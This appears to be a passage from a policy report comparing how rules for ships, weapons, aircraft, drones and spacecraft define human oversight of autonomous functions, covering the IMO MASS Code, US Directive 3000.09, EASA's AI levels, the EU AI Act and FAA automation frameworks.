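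The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them, and anchored ones to become harmless if they break loose. Because nobody controls a mine after laying it, the convention limits how long or where it stays dangerous. It covers only mines that explode on contact, whereas many modern mines react to a ship's sound or magnetism.

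### Which standards cover a submerged vehicle

Classification societies certify ships and marine equipment against their own technical rules. Owners may seek certification for insurance or because a customer requires it. Germanischer Lloyd, now part of DNV, wrote rules for uncrewed submersibles that include autonomous ones, and Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. These rules deal mainly with the soundness of the vehicle, including its pressure hull, batteries, controls and recovery. None appears to specify what a person must be able to do while the vehicle is submerged.

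The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, went further in May 2026 by adopting a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032.

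The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), covers cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not apply to Ghost Shark or Autosub. It is still an example of an international rule on the human role at sea.

Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however automated the ship is. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for a ship at any time. That rule does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for. Under the code, however, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval.

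The master should also have the means to intervene, and the crew or remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. An override of the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. These clauses come close to the definition of a person on the loop, though the code does not specify how much time is "ample".

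Under the code, a ship that can no longer operate within its declared limits should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and tested beforehand. A lost connection may be one reason to do so. The code therefore treats lost contact as abnormal, as the rules for civil drones do, but submarines normally operate out of contact. A submarine's operators could meet the code's condition that they "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions only if the submarine stayed within range of a link good enough for control.

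Other parts of the code would be easier to apply to submarines. The code requires a master to approve the voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system may use it. Someone in an equivalent role could approve a submarine's dive plan and be responsible for the result, even without being able to change the plan during the dive.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag when passing through another country's territorial sea. The rule exists so that the coastal state can identify the vessel. Surfacing would also put an antenna above water, making radio contact with an operator possible, but the rule does not specify who should supervise the vessel.

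### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

Air forces want uncrewed aircraft that can scout, jam radars or fire missiles alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft, and its first two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, began flying in 2025. Boeing builds a similar aircraft in Australia, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Boeing reported that in a December 2025 test an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile after an operator in an E-7A surveillance aircraft authorised the shot. The MQ-28 otherwise largely flew itself.

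*Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) describes a similar division of tasks in an imagined attack on air defences. The Ghost Bats recommend a new formation when a threat appears. The commander, in an F-35 fighter, lets them make small manoeuvres on their own but keeps authority over weapons. Visser, who works for the Australian Defence Force, argues that people should remain the final decision-makers because judging priorities and intent depends on context and somebody has to be accountable for the use of force.

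In another of Visser's scenarios, two F-35s lose most of their communications on the way to a target. The pilots weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, decide to continue, and release long-range missiles that adjust their own route and aim point. The scenario includes no way to stop the missiles after launch, so Visser's description of this as keeping a human in the loop applies only to the launch itself. Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate a way of dividing the work but do not test it.

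### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not say which level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that no single level suits every situation, and that judgement does not have to mean manual control. Commanders can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a weapon that nobody can recall may comply with the directive.

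The directive's 2023 edition does set other conditions:

- Realistic tests have to show that the weapon works as intended, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching it on and off.
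- Senior officials have to approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt.

A drone that attacks only the targets an operator has picked counts as semi-autonomous, even if it loses its link on the way. If its software may pick new targets after the link fails, it is an autonomous weapon and usually needs the senior review.

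In early June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. No revised version appears to have been published by early November, two months after the deadline. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

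The Pentagon has revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the April 2026 text expects a move from systems in which people start an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would take people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it says there are serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes current practice, not the future systems covered by the disputed passages.

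### Judgement before launch or a veto in flight

A commander who approves an attack before launch judges the situation as it is then, or as they expect it to be. With a veto, somebody can respond to what has changed since. How much the veto adds depends partly on how long the weapon operates alone. If events that would change the commander's mind occur at random at a rate $\lambda$, the chance that at least one has happened after a time $t$ is:

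$$P(\text{outdated}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose an event that makes an approval out of date happens once every 100 hours on average. The approval for a missile that flies for ten minutes then has about a 0.2% chance of being out of date on arrival. The chance is about 2% for a drone on a two-hour flight and 91% for a submarine that stays out of contact for ten days. If the submarine surfaced for new orders every day, the chance would reach only about 21% before each contact. The rate is invented, and the real one might be many times higher in a crowded city than in an empty stretch of ocean.

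Those who accept human judgement made in advance point out that armed forces have long used torpedoes, mines and cruise missiles that nobody can call back once released. They also argue that an enemy can easily disable a weapon that needs a live link by jamming the link. Engineers can test limits written beforehand in thousands of simulated attacks, as they do with a rocket's destruct rules.

A live veto can also fail when someone is there to use it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. They had too little time and information to recognise the mistake. This supports the case against relying on a hurried veto, but it equally shows that software can badly misjudge a target, and an unsupervised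 weapon could make the same kind of error.

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners demand "meaningful human control" over each attack, partly on legal grounds. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who cannot reach the weapon cannot call it off. Supporters of advance judgement reply that software could abort the attack when it detects such a change. Critics doubt that software can reliably make the judgements this would require, such as recognising people surrendering or weighing civilian deaths against military gain. They also worry that if a weapon behaves unexpectedly, the commander and the manufacturer could each blame the other.

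The two sides' positions on some weapons are closer than their slogans suggest. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, area and duration, and supervision that allows timely intervention. The US directive also calls for limits on time and area. Tighter limits leave less for a later veto to correct, so a veto matters less for a weapon that may attack only warships in a small area for ten minutes than for a drone that may choose among vehicles near a town for several hours.

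The remaining disagreement is over cases where the limits are loose and the communications link cannot be guaranteed. Submarines are the clearest example. If a law required live control of every attack, a submerged vehicle would have to come up to receive permission before firing. Supporters of live control would accept that restriction, but many naval planners would not, because the submarine might be detected before permission arrived.

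## Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation

The US weapons directive leaves officials to work out which level of human judgement is "appropriate". Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is trying to answer a similar question for civil aviation in more detail. It sorts AI functions into levels by who decides and who can override the decision, and links design requirements to each level. These requirements are still drafts, but EASA has already applied its early guidance to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for a product that existing rules do not fully cover.

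### Who decides at each level

EASA set out three levels of AI in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. At level 1, the AI gives information or advice, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At level 2, the AI can choose and carry out actions, but the user keeps "full oversight and override capability" at all times. At level 3, the AI has full authority. A person monitors it remotely at level 3A and plays no part at level 3B.

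The table places one function on each level. The placements are illustrative, though the radio and taxiing examples resemble cases in the paper's annex.

| Level | Who decides | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person | Use or ignore the information | Outlines the runway on a camera image in haze |
| 1B, help with decisions | The person | Accept or reject the advice | Suggests the next radio frequency |
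| 2A, cooperation | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | Override at any time | Taxis the aircraft along a route the pilot has entered |
| 2B, collaboration | The person and the AI, with a shared goal | Override at any time | Works out a diversion with the pilot and takes on some of the pilot's tasks |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The AI | Step in from a distance | A delivery drone picks its own route around a storm while a supervisor monitors it |
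| 3B, unsupervised automation | The AI | Nothing during the operation | A drone avoids another aircraft after losing its link |

By September 2026, EASA (2026) had also listed a level 0 in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. This level covers AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

The European levels do not distinguish a pilot who is in the loop from one who is on the loop. An AI that acts only after the pilot approves keeps the pilot in the loop, but it is at level 2 because the AI carries out the action. An AI that acts first and lets the pilot object, which puts the pilot on the loop, can also be at level 2. Someone who knows only that a function is at level 2A therefore cannot tell whether it will go ahead if the pilot says nothing. Sheridan and Verplank's older scale put the two arrangements on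 different levels.

A function's level can also depend on the state of the person using it. Over Colorado, two fit pilots monitored Garmin's automatic landing and could have cancelled it, which resembles level 2. If the only pilot were unconscious, the same software would be much closer to level 3B. To classify such a function, a designer has to declare who will be present and in what condition.

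The scale also covers only some software. Issue 02 deals with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, and EASA does not intend it for the rule-based algorithms it already certifies. The levels would not have applied to MCAS on the 737 MAX, which was conventional software, even though its safety relied on pilots. It makes little sense for requirements concerned with the human role to depend on how engineers produced the code.

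### Explanation, alerts and shared awareness at level 2

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI reached its result, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. An accident investigator may want to know how the model works internally, while a pilot needs to understand its latest decision and anticipate what it will do next.

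Designers therefore have to decide, for each output, whether the user needs an explanation, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. The user should be able to ask for more detail, and the system should indicate how reliable its output is. If an AI proposes diverting to a more distant airport, the pilot can check a reason such as "Nearest runway closed, crosswind lower at the second", but not a confidence score of 94%. However, if a supervisor has 22 seconds to respond to a hazard, an explanation that takes ten seconds to read uses nearly half of that time.

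EASA's objectives on alerts rely on the *operational domain*, the declared conditions under which a system may operate. The system should check whether it is still within those conditions and warn the user early enough to take corrective action. For example, a camera system trained to find runways in daylight could warn the pilot at dusk. The check helps less with errors inside the domain, such as when the system mistakes a taxiway for the runway with high confidence in good light. The pilot would get no warning of that error, as with the missed faults in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues.

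Shared awareness applies mainly at level 2B. At level 2A, the AI follows a division of tasks that people set in advance and reports on its actions. At level 2B, it should build its own picture of the situation, help the user build one, and allow the two pictures to be compared. It should also be able to propose alternatives, warn a user who seems to be making a poor decision under time pressure, and reassign tasks.

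This is a sensible response to loss of awareness, since the user takes part in the reasoning instead of just watching the result. It is uncertain whether it would work, and EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the agency's objectives. A persuasive system could also lead a pilot to abandon a correct decision, and responding to it takes attention away from flying.

The override requirement is less precise than the ones on explanation. The user must be able to override "at any time", but EASA's general description of level 2 sets no minimum time that the user must have to do so. A system could therefore fit that description even if its user, nominally on the loop, had too little time to intervene. ECSS, by contrast, requires spacecraft designers to start from a stated reaction time.

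The missing number matters because the user also "consistently remains accountable for the operations" at level 2, even when the AI makes the decision. EASA expects accountability at levels 1 and 2 to work as it does now. For level 3, it wrote in 2024 that handing authority to the AI would require specific thought about who is accountable. Two years later, EASA still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation among the questions authorities should ask applicants. The American Part 108 proposal for drones would make the operating company responsible.

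### The functions EASA would not accept at first

Engineers assign each piece of aircraft software or hardware a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must develop and check it. Level A is for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic outcome, B for a hazardous one, C for a major one and D for a minor one. EASA decided to initially reject machine-learning items at levels A and B, because it had little experience with them and no agreed way to show that they met the hardest objectives. It set equivalent limits for air traffic software.

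That limit applies to *supervised* learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "runway" or "no runway". In *unsupervised* learning, the model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and EASA would initially accept it only at level D. Engineers of conventional systems can sometimes assign lower levels to two independent items that back each other up, but EASA ruled out such reductions for items inside a machine-learning component.

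This policy is cautious, but it relies on the function being classified correctly. A machine-learning version of MCAS with Boeing's "major" rating could have been assigned level C, which is within EASA's limit. If the rating had not counted on the pilots to react, EASA would have excluded the system. Whether EASA excludes a function therefore depends on how much the applicant counts on human action when rating it.

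Human checking can also reduce what a regulator requires of AI used on the ground. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if a separate check fully verifies its output. For example, an engineer could re-examine every X-ray that software has searched for cracks. But after 5,000 correct results, the engineer may start only glancing at the images. The check would then no longer justify exempting the tool, even though the software had not changed.

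### When the user is remote or absent

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers level 3, where the user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). The agenda of EASA's AI conference in August 2025 had already listed a panel on human oversight at level 3, with speakers from Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce (EASA, 2025).

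An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two new kinds of oversight for level 3. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in the person's place. The account is plausible but second-hand. EASA's announcement confirms that the draft covers remote and absent users, but neither the announcement nor EASA's September conference paper mentions delegated oversight.

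If remote oversight works as the blog post describes, the supervisor is only as good as the alerts. Suppose a system makes dangerous errors at a rate $f$, raises an alert for a share $a$ of them, and the supervisor corrects a share $p$ of those in time. The rate of uncorrected errors is:

$$f_{\text{left}} = f\,(1 - a\,p)$$

If a system makes 100 errors and issues alerts for 90 of them, a supervisor who corrects 80% of those 90 fixes 72 errors and leaves 28 uncorrected. Even a perfect supervisor would leave ten uncorrected, because they triggered no alert. The supervisor is on the loop for errors that trigger an alert and effectively out of the loop for the rest.

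An independent checker might do better. If it caught 85 of the 100 errors and put the aircraft into a safe state each time, 15 would remain. Rockets already carry similar checkers in their autonomous flight safety systems. But a checker needs its own sensors and software. If it was trained on the same images as the system it monitors, both may mistake the same taxiway for a runway. An aircraft with passengers also needs a safe state to go to, which a rocket over the ocean does not.

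*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports another proposal, which EASA calls *net safety benefit*. If an AI demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve it. Issue 02 allowed no such reduction. Garmin made a similar case for Autoland, but only for flights that would otherwise probably crash. For other functions, the case for a reduction depends largely on how strictly the board defines what would happen without the AI.

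### Whether a machine can provide human oversight

The blog post presents both kinds of oversight as ways to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI. The article requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely.

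Remote oversight could meet these conditions if the alerts are good and the supervisor has time to act. Delegated oversight has a more basic problem. Article 14 requires natural persons to oversee the AI while it is in use, but here a technical system does the overseeing, and the engineers who design that system do their part before the flight.

The article requires human oversight but allows some flexibility in how people provide it, as EASA could point out. Oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, and the manufacturer may build some of the measures into the product. A checker that blocks an unsafe manoeuvre and informs a control room could be one of those measures. A checker that monitors 50 drones helps a person oversee them if that person can still see their status and ground them, but it replaces the person if nobody can reach the drones.

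Part of the disagreement is about what oversight is for. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents should prefer the checker that leaves 15 errors to the supervisor who leaves 28. But a person can also object to a decision that the software's designers would have considered correct, such as sending every delivery drone over the same school because that route is the shortest. A checker that enforces the designers' limits would allow that route. Human objections matter much more for choices about routes and priorities, where there is usually time to ask someone, than for avoiding a collision a few seconds away.

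Article 14 of the *EU AI Act* does not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves products under EU civil aviation law outside most of its provisions. Article 108 requires only that the European Commission take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "into account" when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

The 2024 version of this duty covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026 an amending regulation extended it to seven more articles of aviation law, including those on aircrew and flight operations (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Council of the EU (2026) text describes this as a technical correction, but it is important for the human role because the rules for crews and operations govern what pilots must do and how they train for it.

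The same regulation treats factory machinery more strictly than aviation. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. These must "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account, while considering the sector's own technical and regulatory features, and the amendment sets no equivalent deadline.

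The Commission could therefore consider Article 14 and still approve a level 3B function that only a machine oversees. There may be good reasons to do so, for example when a drone has lost its link and has to avoid a collision. But regulators should openly justify removing human oversight, using evidence for the particular function. The term "delegated oversight" makes it sound as though a person is still involved.

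### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step toward turning its concept paper from guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace, and addresses human factors and ethics as well as AI assurance.

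The first proposal is generic, and a second is supposed to fit it into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for drones, air taxis, flight operations, pilots' licences and air traffic controllers. Much of the practical human role will depend on the second proposal. For example, a general specification can require an override, but only a rule for drone fleets is likely to address how many aircraft one person may be responsible for overriding.

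In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory staff of CAE, a company that trains pilots and builds simulators, similarly describe the first proposal as a set of high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. This is useful because a rule written around today's neural networks could soon be out of date, but it also leaves more for the applicant and the regulator to settle in each project.

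The consultation was due to last three months but closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its replies to the comments or the second proposal. Until the replies appear, it is hard to know whether manufacturers, airlines or pilots' unions have persuaded the agency to change anything about the human role.

The rulemaking plan also builds on Issue 02, which covers AI only up to level 2. Pilots who supervise an AI from the cockpit are therefore likely to get formal rules before people who supervise level 3 functions remotely, even though a person's ability to intervene is most doubtful with drone fleets and pilotless air taxis.

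### The American roadmap and the industry standard

The main distinction in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is between *learned* AI, which engineers train and then freeze before it enters service, and *learning* AI, which keeps changing while in use. This matters to supervisors because a pilot can learn how a frozen system behaves, but a system that keeps changing may later behave differently. The roadmap has no scale like EASA's.

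The FAA also warns against treating AI like a person. It regards AI as a tool and wants designers and users to have clearly defined responsibilities. EASA's level 2B instead has a human and an AI working as a team towards a shared goal. EASA also keeps the user accountable at level 2, so the legal difference between the two approaches is smaller than their wording suggests. The FAA's wording makes it harder for a manufacturer to suggest that the software shared the blame, while EASA's gives designers more guidance on what information the user needs and when.

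An aircraft manufacturer usually wants approval in both Europe and the United States and would prefer to prove its case only once. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty of aligning the European and US systems to their very different ways of making rules. EASA is building a general framework first, whereas the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and learning from each project.

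A common industry standard could narrow the gap. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are jointly writing one, to be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers how engineers develop a machine-learning component, from choosing the training data to checking the finished model on the aircraft's computer. The drafters have focused first on models that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before they enter service. EASA expects to draw on the standard when it settles its means of compliance.

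The standard will help much less with the human role. Suppose an applicant uses it to show that a camera system finds the runway in 999 of 1,000 approaches. That result does not show whether a pilot would notice the one approach in which the system picked the taxiway. The applicant has to show that the pilot would in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, where Neogi and colleagues found a lack of guidance.

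## What the cases share and what a standard should specify

Regulators have mostly defined the human role separately for aircraft, rockets, drones and spacecraft. The table compares functions from all four. Some of the times come from worked examples and are only illustrative.

| Function | Time to intervene | Contact with a person | Who is at risk | Can someone undo the action? | What people still do |
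|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | Almost none | Pilot on board, perhaps unconscious | The pilot | Yes, by interrupting it | Choose the level of protection, interrupt a recovery |
| Rocket destruction | A few seconds | Radio possible, but not used for the decision | People on the ground, any crew | No | Write the limits, hold the countdown |
| Drone avoiding an aircraft | 22 seconds | Radio link that may fail | People in the aircraft and below | Usually | Handle slower problems |
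| TCAS on an airliner | About half a minute | Pilots on board | Everyone on both aircraft | Yes, until the aircraft are close | Fly the manoeuvre |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Seconds to minutes | Pilots on board | Everyone on board | Yes, if they trim early enough | Notice the movement and correct it |
| Garmin Autoland | Minutes | Pilot on board, perhaps incapacitated | Everyone on board | Yes, by cancelling it | Cancel it if they can fly |
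| Lunar landing | Seconds to minutes | Crew on board, Earth 2.6 seconds away and back | The crew | Only by an abort, if the engines work | In dispute for Starship |
| Mars landing | None | Minutes each way | The lander | No | Map hazards and test beforehand |
| Starlink collision avoidance | Hours | Seconds | Satellites | Yes, with another manoeuvre | Set the risk threshold, take calls |
| Submarine under ice | None | None | The vehicle and its data | No | Decide whether to risk the dive |
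| Submarine laying mines | None while submerged | Only near the surface | Anyone on a passing ship | Rarely | Choose the place, perhaps approve or recall |

### Why designers removed people

Several of these systems act without waiting for a human because there is too little time or no contact. No remote operator can help a Mars lander or a submarine under ice, and a supervisor with several drones will often fail to notice a collision 22 seconds away. Autoland exists because the pilot may be incapacitated, which is also part of the case for automatic ground avoidance.

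Rockets and Starlink do not fit this explanation. The launch ranges automated rocket destruction largely to save money and handle more launches. Starlink's staff have hours to review a manoeuvre, but there are far too many manoeuvres to examine. TCAS is the opposite exception, because pilots have little time and often respond wrongly, yet they still fly the manoeuvre unless the aircraft responds automatically.

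The presence of people on board is a better guide to whether a human can override an autonomous system than the irreversibility of its actions. People on board usually get an override, although passengers in EHang's air taxi have no controls. Nobody can stop a rocket's destruct system after liftoff, even though destroying a rocket is irreversible. Failing to destroy a rocket when necessary can also do irreversible harm.

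A standard should therefore require designers to state why they want to remove a person. If the reason is lack of time, they can show that a human response would take longer than the time available. If the reason is cost or the number of decisions, a person could still do the job, so the designers should have to show that the machine does it at least as well.

### Scales of automation levels

The best-known scale for drones comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common recommendations for uncrewed aircraft. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) uses the scale to assess how functions are automated and what roles the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service provider and regulator have at each level.

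EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates the six levels with speed control. At level 0 the pilot works the throttle without an airspeed reading, and at level 1 the system displays the speed and its limits. At level 2 the pilot chooses a speed and the system adjusts the throttle. At level 3 the system chooses the speed while the pilot supervises, and at level 4 it alerts the pilot only if the speed passes a limit. At level 5 nobody has to monitor or intervene.

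Other scales describe whole aircraft. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), a paper by an FAA specialist, criticises an FAA plan for urban air taxis that classes aircraft by whether a human is "within", "on" or "over" the loop. An aircraft belongs in one category only if all its functions do. The boundaries are also vague, because the description of a person "on the loop", who can take full control when they wish, also fits any airline pilot using an autopilot. An FAA advisory committee on drones went further and seemed to recommend using such levels to set pilot qualifications and equipment.

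Kaliardos counts driving functions to show how much a scale leaves out. Controlling speed, steering and responding to objects are three tasks, each with a normal and a backup mode. Each mode includes doing the task and checking that conditions suit it, and each of those involves a decision and an action, which makes 24 functions (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). If either a person or a machine could do each one, there would be almost 17 million ways to divide them ($2^{24}$). Many would make no sense, but the car industry's standard scale has only six levels.

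The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had rejected such scales ten years earlier. Its *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called studies of autonomy levels "counter-productive" because they focus on the computer instead of its work with the operator. They also wrongly imply that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. In a briefing, the board recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It wanted designers to divide each mental task between person and computer, and to let the division vary with the mission phase and the level of command.

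The cases support the board's objection. The Global Hawk has a human in the loop for its route and on the loop for flight control. The objection is weaker against JARUS, which rates functions, but even a function can change level. A drone whose supervisor can correct its speed at level 3 is effectively at level 5 once the link fails. Level 3 also requires that the supervisor have the information needed to intervene, but a drone could meet that condition and still leave the supervisor too little time to act. A scale can help describe a design, but regulators need more detail to approve one.

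### Requirements for each function

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate tasks, not aircraft. It cites proposals, including work by ASTM, to break automation down by function instead of by level. The FAA sorts each task into one of four categories. The examples in the table are not the FAA's.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? | Example |
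|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | TCAS advises a climb, and the pilot flies it |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | The autopilot flies the TCAS climb |
| Alternative | Yes, in some conditions | No | Yes | Automatic ground avoidance on an F-16 |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | A drone avoids an aircraft after losing its link |

These categories are more useful than a ladder of levels because each implies a different test. A manufacturer that calls a function "supervised" has to show that pilots can recognise and correct its errors. If Boeing had classified MCAS as supervised, it would have had difficulty justifying leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA also does not assume that every task should eventually become autonomous. The Air Current contrasts this with EASA's AI roadmap, which expects fully autonomous airliners after 2050.

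The last category, autonomous automation, has the unrealistic condition that a system must behave properly in "all possible operational conditions", which no test can show. Regulators of rockets and spacecraft accept more practical conditions, such as declared limits and a maximum failure rate. The FAA wants the rigour of its checks to match the risk, and could apply that principle to this category.

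Assessing tasks one by one can also miss problems that arise when they coincide. Suppose a supervisor needs ten seconds for each of three tasks and must finish each within 20 seconds of when it arises. Each task passes on its own, but if all three arise together, the supervisor can finish only two in time. The FAA acknowledges that the combined complexity of automated tasks can become a significant risk, but it sets no limit. According to its *Drone Normalization* (2026), the agency plans to use the framework to allow more complex drone operations between 2026 and 2030.

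### A compulsory override

A simpler standard would require every function to have a human override. AIA, the trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, expects that people's operational control over aircraft "will always be in place". An override can be simple, as in Autoland, where any pilot can cancel the landing with one button.

But an override helps only if someone can use it in time. Cutout switches did not save two MAX crews, and no command from Earth could reach a Mars lander in time. Restoring the officer's override on a rocket would mean either making the computer wait for the officer's decision or letting it fire first, after which the officer could not undo it.

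An override can also cause an accident, for instance if a confused pilot cancels Autoland. A better rule would require an override wherever people can use it safely within the time budget, and require designers to justify any function without one. A manufacturer would show that an override works by testing people who do not know when the fault is coming and counting how many respond correctly in time.

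### Removing people when the evidence supports it

A standard could also allow any division of work between people and automation that makes the operation safer overall. EASA has reportedly drafted a limited version of this approach for AI. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, an ASTM white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, recommends a method that counts both the risks automation removes and those it introduces.

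European drone rules already connect the human role to an overall risk target. Under the method in EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the permitted rate of losing control of a drone determines the requirements for its design, staff and operating company. An older list of the method's safety objectives, reproduced in *Anexo E Niveles de integridad y garantia de los Objetivos de seguridad* (2024), includes recovering safely from human error and evaluating whether the controls and displays suit the mission.

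A fair comparison must also include the accidents people prevent. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026) that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with it without difficulty. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it.

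Most of those malfunctions are probably minor, but even a few serious ones would matter. A million flights would include about 200,000 with a malfunction. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of these would end in an accident without a pilot, pilots would prevent 20 accidents per million flights. Nobody has measured the real share. Kaliardos adds that automation often replaces one kind of human error with another, such as misunderstanding what the automation is doing.

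This approach works best for functions that run often. SpaceX can learn from more than 200,000 satellite manoeuvres in six months, whereas a lunar lander may fly only a few times before it carries people. If regulators demanded statistical proof for both, SpaceX could automate the satellites but would have to keep the lander's manual controls. That would be reasonable if tests showed the crew could use the controls.

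### Designing people and automation as a team

Pritchett wants automation to report what it is doing and why, adapt when goals change, detect its own limits and request help. It should also explain its plan in terms a busy pilot can use, as one pilot does when telling another that they will slow down if they hit turbulence. She thinks most current automation cannot detect its own limits, so the supervisor has to wait for a failure and catch it in time. She rejects the choice between keeping this passive supervisor and removing the person.

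The FAA regards all automation and AI as tools, and tells designers to avoid the word "teaming". Kaliardos points out that the FAA does not accept "situation awareness" alone as the purpose of a display. A manufacturer describes the purpose of the TCAS traffic display more precisely, for instance as helping pilots find another aircraft by eye.

Much of this disagreement disappears if designers turn Pritchett's aims into measurable functions. For example, "knows its limits" could become "alerts the pilot at least 20 seconds before leaving its operational domain", which a tester can check without deciding whether the machine is a teammate.

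The FAA and Pritchett still differ on how to divide the work. The FAA assigns tasks separately, while Pritchett thinks designers must also plan how the tasks depend on each other. Her group tested part of this idea in a simulation described by Neogi and colleagues. Five delivery vehicles made 60 flights in a simulated day, and one had a worn battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when those in the simulation checked on one another.

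No form of monitoring caught the fault perfectly without false alarms. Accuracy depended heavily on timing and on how information was shared. Monitoring also added work, and as other work increased, checks came too late or not at all. A missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing is wrong, so airlines make monitoring an explicit duty. The study simulated one kind of operation, but it suggests that a standard should require scheduled checks and reserve time for them instead of just telling someone to "monitor".

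Team design also has limits. Automation can request help only if it detects a problem, and Schiaparelli's software acted on a false altitude without detecting the error. When an F-16 is seconds from hitting the ground, there is also no time for its automation to explain its actions.

### Responsible for someone else's decision

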